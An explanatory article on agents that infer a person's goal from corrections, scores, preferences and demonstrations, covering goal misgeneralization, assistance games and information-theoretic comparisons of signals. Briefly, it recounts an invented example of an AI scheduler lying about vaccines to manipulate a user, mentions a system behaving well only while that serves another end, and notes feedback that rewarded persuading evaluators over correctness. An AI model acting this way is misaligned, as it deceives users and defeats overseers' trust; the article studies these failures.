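# Language Corrections, Scores and Preferences as Goal Signals for Trained Agents

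## Goals given by feedback instead of fixed in training

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot arm controller, a character in a simulated maze, or a language model that can use tools. Designers often give an agent its goal by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights (the numbers inside its neural network) to make well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. When training stops, the weights stop changing, so the agent keeps whatever goal it has learned.

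A smaller body of work aims to build agents that learn their goal while they are being used. Such an agent is trained on many tasks. Its weights are then frozen, and it infers what a particular person wants from the feedback that person gives while it acts, which may be a spoken or written correction, a score, or a choice between two attempts. The person the agent should serve is called its principal, though during training a program called the scripted teacher usually takes the person's place. Such agents are useful because people want different things, and because a goal fixed in training is sometimes the wrong goal, even when the designers wrote the reward correctly.

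### Proxy goals

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still handled obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Moving right was a proxy goal, which matched the intended goal throughout training but not afterwards.

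Nobody had made a mistake in the reward. That separates the case from goal misspecification, for which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an experiment where feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. In CoinRun the feedback was right and simply fitted more than one goal. (Talk of an agent "pursuing" something needs a little care. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, mean only that an observer can describe the behaviour as solving a certain task. Their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally, or to desire anything.)

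*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple bound on how rare the exceptions must be for this to happen. In its example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". Total reward is scaled to run from 0 to 1, α is the share of training mazes in which the two goals can require different behaviour, and ε is how far below the best possible average score training may stop. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy that training would accept goes to the corner wherever the cheese is. Ignoring the cheese lowers the average score by at most α, so if one maze in a thousand is an exception, the loss is at most 0.001, and imperfect training may never remove it. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. In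 CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that picks mazes to maximise the agent's regret, meaning its shortfall against the best policy for that maze. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can increase regret by moving it. In theory this prevents the failure, but in their grid-world experiments it only made the failure less common. The method also requires a single true goal and a reward that tracks it reliably even in unusual cases, so it helps a designer who knows what the agent should want, but not one whose users each want something different.

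Retraining an agent for each new goal is also imperfect, because attraction to the old goal can persist. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then trained copies of them to reach a different object. When tested in mazes containing two objects, the retrained copies were still attracted to features of the old goal, even those that played no part in the new one. These are small networks in toy mazes, but something similar seems to occur when a language model receives its goal in a prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a model that moved reliably through grid worlds was still drawn off course by goal-like objects of no use to the task. The paper conjectures that associations from training,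 such as the link between keys and progress in games, were competing with the prompt.

### Making the goal change every episode

Suppose instead that the goal changes with each training episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. A home robot must bring its principal one of eight mugs, and the right mug is chosen at random in every episode. A robot that always brings the green mug succeeds an eighth of the time, so its shortfall in the bound above is seven-eighths, which any serious training process would reduce. To do better, the robot must use what it can observe about which mug is right in the current episode. Anything it observes during the episode that bears on the principal's hidden goal is a goal signal.

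Researchers usually write this down as an assistance game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give the full definition, and trace the idea to work by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, who called it respectively a hidden-goal Markov decision process and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. At the start of an episode a goal θ and a starting state are drawn at random together. The principal sees θ and the agent does not. Both then act in the same environment, step by step, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The principal's actions follow a policy $\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$, a probability for each action given the state and the goal. The agent's policy is $\pi_R(a \mid h)$, where $h$ is the history of states and actions so far, and θ appears nowhere in it. Training looks for the agent policy that maximises

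$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ and the average running over goals as well as over chance events.

An ideal agent in this position keeps a belief, a probability for each candidate goal, and revises it by Bayes' theorem whenever the principal does something: $b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$. A goal gains probability to the extent that a person who had it would have acted this way. The whole inference therefore depends on a choice model, an assumption about how people with a given goal behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the revision depends on the principal's entire policy and not just on the action observed. For example, if she speaks up whenever the robot reaches for the wrong mug, her silence is evidence that it has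 chosen the right one, but this evidence is much weaker if she is often distracted.

An agent may fail to learn to solve a problem even when the problem is set up correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version in Minecraft, a game of placing and breaking blocks, where the hidden goal is a house that only the simulated human can see and the number of possible houses is around 10<sup>400</sup>. Each correct block earns +1 and each incorrect one −1. Agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm built almost none of the house, and the best-tuned variant built about 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues think the agents mainly learned early in training that placing blocks tends to lose points, so they settled into doing very little. Their own method, which trains a network to predict the human's actions and plans ahead with those predictions, built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated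 human's work from 200 actions to 158. It also responded to corrections. In one episode the assistant had built the walls too high, and after the human broke a single block, the assistant removed the rest of the excess.

### Two loops of learning

Training of this kind contains two learning processes, one inside the other. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) calls them the outer loop and the inner loop. The outer loop, or meta-training, runs over many tasks and changes the weights. In the inner loop, the agent learns from its experience of the current task.

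*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) is a clear early example of an agent that works out its task from reward. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step. At each step it receives the new state of the environment, its own last action and the resulting reward. Its internal state persists across episodes of the same task and resets when a new task begins. Because training maximises total reward across those episodes, it favours networks that use early steps to find out which task they are in. On slot-machine problems with ten arms and a hundred pulls, the trained network collected an average reward of 83.5, against 49.9 for random pulling and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a strong hand-designed method. With fifty arms and five hundred pulls, it fell behind the Gittins index, 438.9 to 463.7. Ordinary training can therefore produce a learning procedure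 close to an expert one, though less reliably as the problem grows.

The weights don't change during any of those pulls. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the inner loop as taking place in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes as it runs, and notes that this loop can continue when the weights are frozen. This is in-context adaptation. The agent may hold something like an explicit belief about which task it faces, or it may just map its history to an action. Beck and colleagues treat both as legitimate solutions but warn that either way the learned procedure fits its training tasks and may do worse on others.

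In *RL²*, the agent infers its task from the reward, which it continues to receive after training. A kitchen has no reward function, so feedback from people can take its place. If the principal's sentences replace the reward in the agent's history, the same two loops produce an agent that learns from corrections. Comparisons can also replace the reward.

Giving an agent its goal through feedback differs from the usual method of learning from human feedback, which is behind most chat assistants. In that method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning changes the assistant's weights to score well on the prediction. The comparisons come from hired annotators before most users arrive, and they yield one policy for everyone. Laidlaw and colleagues add that rewarding single, highly rated replies gives a model little reason to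 stay uncertain about what a user wants, or to ask. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ordinary preference-based learning, which trains and tests on the same task, with an agent that must handle a new task from a few comparisons with no change to its parameters. The same comparison between two answers can thus alter the weights or only what the agent does for the rest of the episode. The outer loop of training still changes the weights, and it could use human feedback to do so.

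### Four signals for one errand

Go back to the robot and the eight mugs. The principal wants the green one, for use at her desk.

She could get up and fetch it while the robot watches. That is a demonstration, and it carries information about how to do the job as well as what the job is. It leaves her reasons open, since perhaps she likes green and perhaps that mug stood nearest the edge of the shelf, and the robot may not discover which until somebody rearranges the mugs. It also has a cost, which Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, single out: the person must be able to perform the task, and for some tasks that is cumbersome or impossible. (For an errand it defeats the purpose.)

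A language correction is a sentence, given during or after an attempt, that tells the agent what to change. For example, if a robot brings someone a white mug, she can tell it "no, the green one next to it". The correction's meaning depends on the attempt, because the robot can't interpret "next to it" without a record of which mug it picked up. For that reason, the agent that Co-Reyes and colleagues built, the first of its kind as far as they knew, takes in its earlier attempts along with the corrections to them. They point out that corrections also suit goals that are hard to state in advance. It is easier to steer a robot to the right spot on a table by telling it which way to move than to give the spot's coordinates.

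When a robot fetches one of eight mugs, the person who asked for it might only say "wrong" or "three out of ten". This is evaluative feedback, which judges the attempt without indicating what to do instead. "Wrong" rules out that mug, provided the robot knows that the person means the mug. A three could mean that they disliked the colour or that the errand took too long.

A user can also give a robot feedback by comparing its attempts. If it brings her a white mug on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday, she can tell it that Tuesday's was better. She does not have to put her goal into words, and neither attempt has to be right. Dong and colleagues distinguish preferences between two actions at a single step from preferences between two whole attempts. Preferences between whole attempts are vaguer, because the attempts may have differed in several ways and the user has not told the robot which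 difference mattered.

Co-Reyes and colleagues consider language far more informative than preferences, but they offer this as motivation for their project and do not measure it. Calculating how much information each signal carries requires a choice model for that signal.

### A proxy made out of the signal

Changing the goal every episode means an agent is not rewarded for pursuing any fixed goal, but it can still learn to pursue a proxy. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode, so no fixed route could succeed. In training, a partner bot sometimes accompanied the agent and always took the correct route, and the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the order. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that took a wrong route, the agent followed it too, repeatedly losing points and scoring far below a policy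 of random moves. The agent received its own past reward as an input throughout, so it had evidence that something was wrong.

In this training the goal varied, but the signal was equally reliable throughout. "Visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" earned the same reward whenever the partner was present. CoinRun had the same ambiguity between reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall, but here the ambiguity is in how the agent gets its goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in misgeneralization. The agent's original developers suggested training with a wider range of partners, including some bad ones. Shah and colleagues favor more diverse training and report that it fixed the CoinRun failure when they tried it, but they doubt that designers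 can foresee every kind of diversity they will need.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which predates most of these experiments, considers a trained system that pursues the training objective by modeling it and, in effect, pointing to that model. An agent that infers its principal's goal from signals resembles this. A more troubling possibility is that a system with a good model of what its trainers want could use that model to behave well only while doing so served some other end. That argument depends on several further conditions, and none of the agents described so far is evidence for it.

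### Corrections of goal, and corrections of method or fact

For an agent that learns from corrections, the counterpart of the partner bot is a scripted teacher that is never wrong. If every correction in training is accurate, the agent can earn full reward by always doing what the corrections ask, so it never has to learn when to check one.

Whether a correction should set the robot's goal depends on what the correction is about. When the principal says "I wanted the other mug", she is talking about her own goal, so she has nearly the final say, and the robot has no better source. When she looks at the shopping receipt and says "that sum is wrong", she is making a claim about arithmetic and may be mistaken. A robot that doesn't distinguish the two will either treat both remarks as goals and change a correct total to please her, or treat both as claims to be tested and argue with her about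 which mug she wants.

Shah and colleagues illustrate a misgeneralized goal with an invented dialogue that contains both kinds. Before the COVID pandemic, an AI scheduler learned to book restaurant tables for a woman named Alice. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. In the intended version of the conversation, the scheduler simply arranges it. In the bad version, it tells her that she would enjoy the restaurant more. When she mentions not wanting to fall ill, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease, and she gives in.

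Her request for a video call needed no evidence, but the claim about vaccines did, and the scheduler got that claim wrong. Her final "okay then" is hard to classify because it sincerely states what she now wants but rests on a falsehood. The principal's say over the goal is therefore not quite final. People can also misspeak, or ask for something they would drop at once if they knew one more fact.

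A correction about method can express either a prediction or a preference, and the same words can serve for both. A user who tells a robot "Don't put that mug in the dishwasher" may be predicting that the glaze will crack, which the robot could check. She may also just be saying how she likes things done in her house, in which case there is nothing to check.

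## Theory: how much each kind of signal can reveal about a goal

To compare a demonstration with a score or a sentence, a designer needs one choice model that covers all three. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build one by treating every signal as a choice. A person picks one option from a set, often without noticing, and tends to pick options that serve her goal. For instance, someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot can learn something about her goal from that choice.

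### One formula for many signals

Suppose her goal is θ and $r_\theta$ is the matching reward function. She picks option $c$ from the set $C$ with probability

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r_\theta(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r_\theta(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

The grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a path across a room but not a sentence or the press of a button. If an option corresponds to several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. The number β describes how reliably she picks well. At zero she picks at random, and at high values she almost always picks the best option. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by noting that, among all choice distributions whose average reward is within a fixed margin of the best option's, it has the highest entropy, so using it adds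 the fewest further assumptions.

The set of options changes from signal to signal. Let ξ stand for a trajectory, meaning one complete run of behaviour. Someone who gives a demonstration could have shown any trajectory in the set Ξ, while someone who states a preference had only two to pick from:

$$P(\xi_D \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(\xi_D)}}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} e^{\beta r_\theta(\xi)}}, \qquad P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta r_\theta(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta r_\theta(\xi_2)}}.$$

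The probability formulas for demonstrations and preferences have similar numerators, but the denominator for a demonstration has more terms. A demonstration reveals more about the goal because the demonstrator chose it over every other trajectory they could have shown, while a preference compares only two attempts.

A verdict of "right" or "wrong" also has two options, but it is less obvious what "wrong" stands for. Jeon and colleagues ground "right" in the trajectory $\xi_R$ that the robot produced and "wrong" in the trajectory that the person had expected from it, because studies show that people praise and blame relative to their expectations:

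$$P(\text{right} \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(\xi_R)}}{e^{\beta r_\theta(\xi_R)} + e^{\beta r_\theta(\xi_{\text{expected}})}}.$$

A score out of ten doesn't fit this scheme as well. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to predict the score $v$ by minimizing squared error. This amounts to assuming that the score is the attempt's true reward plus Gaussian noise with some standard deviation $\sigma$, so that $P(v \mid \theta) \propto \exp(-(v - r_\theta(\xi_R))^2 / 2\sigma^2)$.

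Corrections come in two forms. If she pushes a robot arm off its path, her options are all the pushes she could have given, and each one stands for the path it would produce, bent smoothly around the push. If she speaks, her options are the sentences λ she might have said, and each sentence stands for the trajectories that fit it (given the attempt she is correcting), all weighted equally. With $\bar r_\theta(\lambda)$ for the average reward of those trajectories,

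$$P(\lambda \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar r_\theta(\lambda)}}{\sum_{\lambda'} e^{\beta \bar r_\theta(\lambda')}}.$$

The sum over other sentences accounts for what the speaker could have said instead. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have told it to. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues note that their formula for language is equivalent to a standard model of it.

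For every kind of signal, the robot updates its belief as in the assistance game, but with the choice formula in place of the principal's policy: $b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, P(c \mid \theta, C)$.

If a person gives several signals that are independent given the goal, the robot multiplies their likelihoods and can use a separate β for each type. Jeon and colleagues add that the type of signal she chooses also gives evidence about the goal. If she hits the off switch when she could have said "a bit to the left", the robot was probably doing something worse than drifting right.

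### Counting bits on a small grid

In this example, a robot is in a room marked out as a 4×4 grid, with a different object on each of the 16 squares, and one of the objects is red. The principal wants the robot to go either to a particular square or to a particular object, so there are 32 possible goals, which the robot initially treats as equally likely. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The robot starts with 5 bits of uncertainty, because halving 32 possibilities five times leaves one. The information in a signal is the uncertainty it removes, averaged over the answers the principal might give. We assume at first that she makes no mistakes.

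If she demonstrates by walking to the red object and stopping there, she eliminates 30 of the 32 goals. Two remain because she may want either that object or that square. The demonstration therefore provides 4 bits of information about her goal.

Suppose the robot instead tries a square and hears only "right" or "wrong". The square is right for 2 of the 32 goals. "Right" would give 4 bits, as much as the demonstration, but "wrong" leaves 30 goals possible and gives only 0.09. Weighted by how often she would give each answer, the verdict gives $\tfrac{1}{16}(4) + \tfrac{15}{16}(0.093) \approx 0.34$ bits. If the robot tries the squares one by one, it needs between eight and nine verdicts on average to identify the right one. A score can give much more information if it has enough levels and she uses them consistently. For example, if the robot tries a corner and the score gives the exact number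 of steps up, down or sideways from there to the right square, the answer provides about 2.7 bits.

A preference between two attempts can't be worth more than 1 bit, because it has only two possible answers, and it reaches 1 bit only when each answer fits half of the goals. The robot can arrange this if she prefers attempts that end closer to her target. It shows her one attempt that ends at the left edge of a row and one that ends at the right edge, and her answer tells it which half of the room to look in. If she answers wrongly 10% of the time, the value falls to about 0.53 bits. Near misses matter a lot here. Suppose she cares only about success and finds both attempts equally useless for most goals. If the robot makes her choose anyway, she might as well toss a coin, and the preference is worth an eighth of a bit. (Letting her answer "neither" raises that to 0.67.)

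Sentences vary more than any other signal in how much they reveal about the goal. "It is in the top left quarter" leaves four squares and so eight possible goals, which gives 2 bits. "The red one, wherever it is" leaves a single goal and gives all 5 bits, if the robot understands it. The words "wherever it is" provide the last bit, because "the red one" alone could be a way of pointing at a square. Even without those words, a robot that reasons pragmatically would lean towards the object, since a person who cared about the square would probably have named the square.

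| Signal | Goals left | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" or "wrong" about one attempt | 2 or 30 | about 0.34 on average |
| Preference, wrong 10% of the time | 32, no longer equally likely | at most about 0.53 |
| Preference, never wrong | 16 at best | at most 1 |
| "It is in the top left quarter" | 8 | 2 |
| Demonstration | 2 | 4 |
| "The red one, wherever it is" | 1 | 5 |

The grid supports Co-Reyes and colleagues' assumption that a correction in words can give an agent far more information than a preference. But it doesn't establish a general ranking of language and demonstration, because one of the two sentences gives much less information than the demonstration and the other gives more.

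The missing bit in the demonstration doesn't affect the robot's success as long as the objects stay put. The robot goes to the square with the red object on it and succeeds whichever goal she had. Once somebody shuffles the objects at random, the red object is probably on a different square. The robot has no grounds for choosing between the old square and the object, so its chance of success drops from 100% to about 53%. (The chance is slightly above 50% because the red object lands back on its old square one time in sixteen.) The robot that heard "the red one, wherever it is" still succeeds every time. Testing for success before the shuffle would not have revealed this difference between the two robots.

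Mistakes also reduce the information in the demonstration. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and β is 5, the choice formula predicts that she will walk to the right square 91% of the time, so the demonstration gives about 3.2 bits instead of 4. With the same β, she would choose correctly between one right and one wrong square more than 99% of the time, because there is only one wrong option. The formula therefore predicts that people make fewer mistakes when they have fewer options. That may not be true of real teachers, who depart from the formula in ways that experiments have measured.

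How much the robot can learn from a single act also depends on the options it assumes she had. Suppose the robot stops at the wrong square and she pushes it to the right one. If the robot assumes that she could have pushed it to any square, the push gives it 4 bits, as a demonstration would. If it assumes only that she prefers the new square to the old one, the push gives it an eighth of a bit. Jeon and colleagues list both interpretations, using the name "improvement" for the comparison, and working systems use both.

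### What optimal behaviour cannot settle

If nothing in the room ever moved, the robot could watch a thousand perfect demonstrations and still not know whether the demonstrator wanted the square or the object. From a perfect demonstration $\xi_D$, the robot can infer only that $r_\theta(\xi_D) \geq r_\theta(\xi)$ for every trajectory $\xi$ that the demonstrator could have shown instead. The choice formula reduces to these inequalities as $\beta$ grows without limit. Any reward function that satisfies all of them remains possible, including one that is zero everywhere, under which all trajectories tie.

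Some of the leftover ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best behaviour. If we give the robot a point for entering the kitchen and take one away for leaving, the total reward for any errand that starts and ends outside the kitchen stays the same. A robot that inferred the version with the kitchen points would therefore behave the same way on such errands.

The ambiguity between square and object is different, because the two goals lead to different behaviour as soon as someone rearranges the room. CoinRun has the same ambiguity when the coin is always at the end of the level, except that here the two candidate goals are in the robot's belief instead of its weights. This is an improvement, since an agent with an explicit belief can notice that two goals are still possible and ask about them. More demonstrations in the same arrangement would not help it tell the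 goals apart, but a single demonstration in the rearranged room almost certainly would. So would a preference between an attempt that ended at the old square and one that ended at the red object.

A signal also provides no evidence about anything its options have in common. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world containing a rug and a destination. If a person prefers a route that avoids the rug to one that crosses it, that preference rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug. It provides no evidence about whether the person wants the robot to reach the destination, because both routes end there. A demonstration does, because the person could have shown a route that ended somewhere else.

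Perfect choices also don't reveal how much the person cares. If she always picks the green mug over the white one, the robot learns that she prefers it, but not whether she would wait ten minutes for it to come out of the dishwasher. Imperfect choices reveal more about the strength of her preference. According to the choice formula, the probability that she picks green depends on β times the difference in reward, so a person who picks it 99% of the time cares more than one who picks it 60% of the time, provided that they are equally careful. But the data determine only the product of β and the difference, so a robot that doesn't know β cannot distinguish a careless person with strong tastes from a careful person with weak ones.

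### When the robot is wrong about the options

The analysis so far has assumed that the robot knows which options the principal had. It does know them for a preference, because it showed her the two attempts, but for a demonstration or a correction it has to guess. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study the effects of wrong guesses in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, duller-looking pack beside it, which had more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

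The same thing can happen in the 4×4 room. Suppose the object the principal wants is in the top left corner, but she can't get to the top row and the robot doesn't know this. The best demonstration she can give is to walk to the square just below. The robot gains 4 bits, as before, but its update eliminates her real goal. Bits measure how far a signal moves the robot's belief, whether or not it moves towards the truth.

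Freedman and colleagues simulated errors of this kind in four 20×20 grids with patches of lava and a destination in one corner. The true reward penalised lava and time, and the robot had to infer the size of both penalties from one demonstration. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in her own set of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. The researchers measured regret, which is how far the robot's route fell short of the one it would have chosen if it had known her options. They did this for 24 pairs of option sets for each type of error.

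The median regret was zero for every type of error, because the robot's belief usually didn't shift enough to change its best route, but the averages differed widely. When the person could give the best demonstration and the robot correctly assumed so, average regret was close to zero: 0.04 if the set of options the robot assumed she had was too small, −0.04 if it was too large, and −0.001 if each set contained something the other lacked. (Regret can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to push the robot's belief towards the truth.) When the person could not give the best demonstration but the robot assumed she could, average regret was 0.228 if the robot's set included all her real options plus some imaginary ones, and 2.059 if it also left out some of her real options. In that last case the standard deviation was 6.4 and the worst regret was 24.7, so a few very bad outcomes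 account for much of the average.

In the disastrous cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from, and the one she chose was the worst in the robot's set. It was the longest and crossed the most lava. The robot assumed she could have taken a shorter route with less lava, so it inferred that she preferred long routes through lava, the opposite of what she wanted. A robot that follows the formula correctly will make this error. If the robot's set includes all of her real options, the error can't be quite as extreme, because the set then contains the routes she turned down, which were worse than the one she took.

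Freedman and colleagues also prove that these errors cancel out under some conditions. If the person would give the same demonstration from either set, and each set is as likely to be hers as the robot's, the expected regret is zero, because swapping the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain. This depends on errors being symmetrical, and people's blind spots probably aren't. In a further test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the destination, as many people would on hearing the word "goal", while the robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never arrived. This extra route led to a regret of 0.666. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options, and their averages support that, but in this test the regret came from assuming too many.

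The robot can easily catch one kind of error in its model, where the person does something the model treats as impossible. It can then fall back on a safe default.

### When language feedback is enough to learn from

A person can say far more things than she can demonstrate, so a designer has little hope of listing everything she might say, let alone modelling how she chooses among the options. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for such a model. In its setting, an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives a comment on it, but never sees its reward. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as "the user enjoys fantasy films from this century", each of which describes the problem completely enough to determine which actions earn reward. The agent only needs to recognise when a comment contradicts a hypothesis,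 not predict what a person would say if the hypothesis were true.

Xu and colleagues prove that an agent can learn to act well in this setting, despite never seeing a reward, if three conditions hold:

- The true hypothesis is among those the agent considers. The agent must also be able to work out, for any hypothesis, how much reward each action would earn if that hypothesis were true.
- The agent can interpret the feedback. Formally, it has a verifier, a function that takes an action, a comment and a hypothesis, and returns zero if they are consistent and a penalty if they are not.
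- The feedback is unbiased. Individual comments may be wrong, but for every action, the hypothesis that actually generated the comments must have an average penalty at least as low as any other's.

They illustrate a verifier with a guessing game about a coin whose chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent calls heads and hears "match". A match would be impossible if the chance were 0, so the verifier eliminates that hypothesis and keeps the other two. If the agent had missed and heard "your guess was too optimistic; the coin seems tail-heavy", a good verifier could have extracted more information from that comment than from a plain "miss".

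The peanut robot fails the unbiasedness condition. It interprets each purchase in a way that penalises the true hypothesis, that the shopper likes cheap peanuts, more than the false one, that she likes flashy packaging. Watching her shop for another year would only make it more confident in the false hypothesis. A scripted teacher that is never wrong easily satisfies the condition, but it is much less certain that the people an agent meets later will.

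Xu and colleagues measure how hard a problem is by its transfer eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest series of attempts in which each attempt's reward could still surprise the agent, even given the feedback on all the earlier ones. They calculate it for an agent that must find a hidden sequence of $L$ reasoning steps, with $|S|$ candidates for each step. If the agent learns only whether the whole sequence is right, the dimension is of order $|S|^L$. If the feedback identifies the first wrong step, it is of order $|S|L$, and if the feedback also corrects that step, it is of order $L$. A demonstration of the full sequence reduces it to a constant. With four steps and ten candidates for each, the dimension in these four cases is on the order of 10,000, 40, 4 and 1.

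Demonstration reveals the most about the goal in Xu and colleagues' problem, which has exactly one correct answer, because showing that answer leaves nothing else to learn. In the 4×4 room, a good sentence revealed more than a demonstration because the principal's behaviour had two possible explanations, and she could give the right one in words but not by walking.

Xu and colleagues also show that feedback is never harder to learn from than reward itself if it separates hypotheses at least as well as their rewards do. Not all language meets that standard. Random text makes the dimension infinite. So do some comments that are perfectly useful: if the feedback always names the best action but reveals nothing about how good the other actions are, the dimension is unbounded, yet the agent can solve the problem in one step by doing what it is told. Xu and colleagues present this as a gap in their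 own theory. Their algorithm, HELiX, handles the case by checking whether all the hypotheses that remain agree on a best action. If they do, it stops exploring and takes that action. (This is the position of the robot in the room after the demonstration. "Square" and "object" agree about where to go, and the robot can act without choosing between them until someone shuffles the objects.)

When the three conditions hold, HELiX's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ times the square root of the dimension, so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. A practical version replaces the mathematics with a language model, which proposes several hypotheses, suggests an action for each, and scores every action under every hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this version earned more reward on Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model asked to reason its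 way to one action at a time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't carry over to this version, because nobody can show that a language model's guesses include the true hypothesis or that its scores are fair.

How much language feedback reveals also depends on how the teacher uses it. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (2024) studies an agent that responds to an instruction and a teacher who replies with the instruction that the response would have suited. If a robot fetched the wrong mug, the teacher might say, "That's what I'd have wanted if I had asked for the blue one." The paper proves that for any algorithm there are cases where the total shortfall over $T$ rounds is at least of order $\sqrt{KT}$, where $K$ is the number of possible responses. That is tolerable with 16 mugs, but it makes learning impractical for a system that can produce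 any paragraph of English, unless the designer can assume some structure that relates responses to instructions, so that feedback on one response carries over to similar ones.

### Simulated learners that choose and combine signals

These counts are accurate only if the choice model behind them is. In the following simulations, the designers wrote down a choice model, and the program uses it to infer a reward function explicitly from each signal. A meta-trained agent instead learns an implicit choice model from its scripted teacher. For example, in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) reward a language model for reaching correct answers after a teacher's hints, and training determines how the model reads a hint. How much such agents gain from each correction has to be measured separately.

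A robot could use the choice formula to calculate how much information it expects from each type of signal, given what it already believes, and request the most informative. Jeon and colleagues tried this in small simulated environments and found that demonstrations were best to ask for at the start, when the robot knew little, and preferences became better later, for fine-tuning. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) had already used that order in their DemPref system. They argued that good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics, while preferences alone are very inefficient because the robot must learn a complicated function from one-bit answers.

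In *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023), the robot chooses at each step whether to ask for a demonstration, a correction, a preference, or a right-or-wrong verdict. It keeps a sample of candidate reward functions, each a set of weights on features of a trajectory. It uses the choice formula to find the question of each type that it expects to learn the most from, then asks the best of the four. Fitzgerald and colleagues tested this on four simulated problems: estimating eight hidden weights directly, controlling a simple physical system, landing a spacecraft, and arranging toppings on a pizza. The teacher was a program that knew the true reward and answered according to it.

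When all queries were treated as equally demanding, the robot asked for one demonstration and then switched to preferences, though in the spacecraft problem it sometimes went back to demonstrations. In the weight-estimation problem, where demonstrations were not available, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 queries and preferences after that. So the value of a signal depends on what the robot already knows, and a fixed ranking of signals would have been wrong at some stage.

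Fitzgerald and colleagues then assigned costs of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a preference and 5 to a verdict. With these costs, the robot asked for more verdicts, sometimes at the start and sometimes in the middle. They describe this as maximising information relative to cost, but their formula divides information by the logarithm of cost. A demonstration costs four times as much as a verdict, yet it needs only about 1.9 times as much information to be chosen. This ratio also depends on the units of cost, which it shouldn't. If every cost were ten times higher, it would fall to about 1.4. The costs were examples, not measurements of human effort, so the exact mixture of queries doesn't mean much.

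On average across the problems, the robot learned more accurate rewards than DemPref or any learner restricted to one type of query. Its advantage was largest when it had to ask all 20 queries from the same starting position. A good demonstrator does roughly the same thing each time from the same position, so a second demonstration adds almost no information. A learner that can switch to another type of query avoids this problem.

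The largest reservation is that the teacher never made a mistake. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that a slightly poor demonstration is still roughly right, whereas a mistaken verdict means the opposite of what the teacher intended. Their robot used β = 20 for every type of query, and it might have chosen quite different questions with real people and a separate β for each type. Their model also uses the weak kind of correction, in which the corrected trajectory only has to be better than the original.

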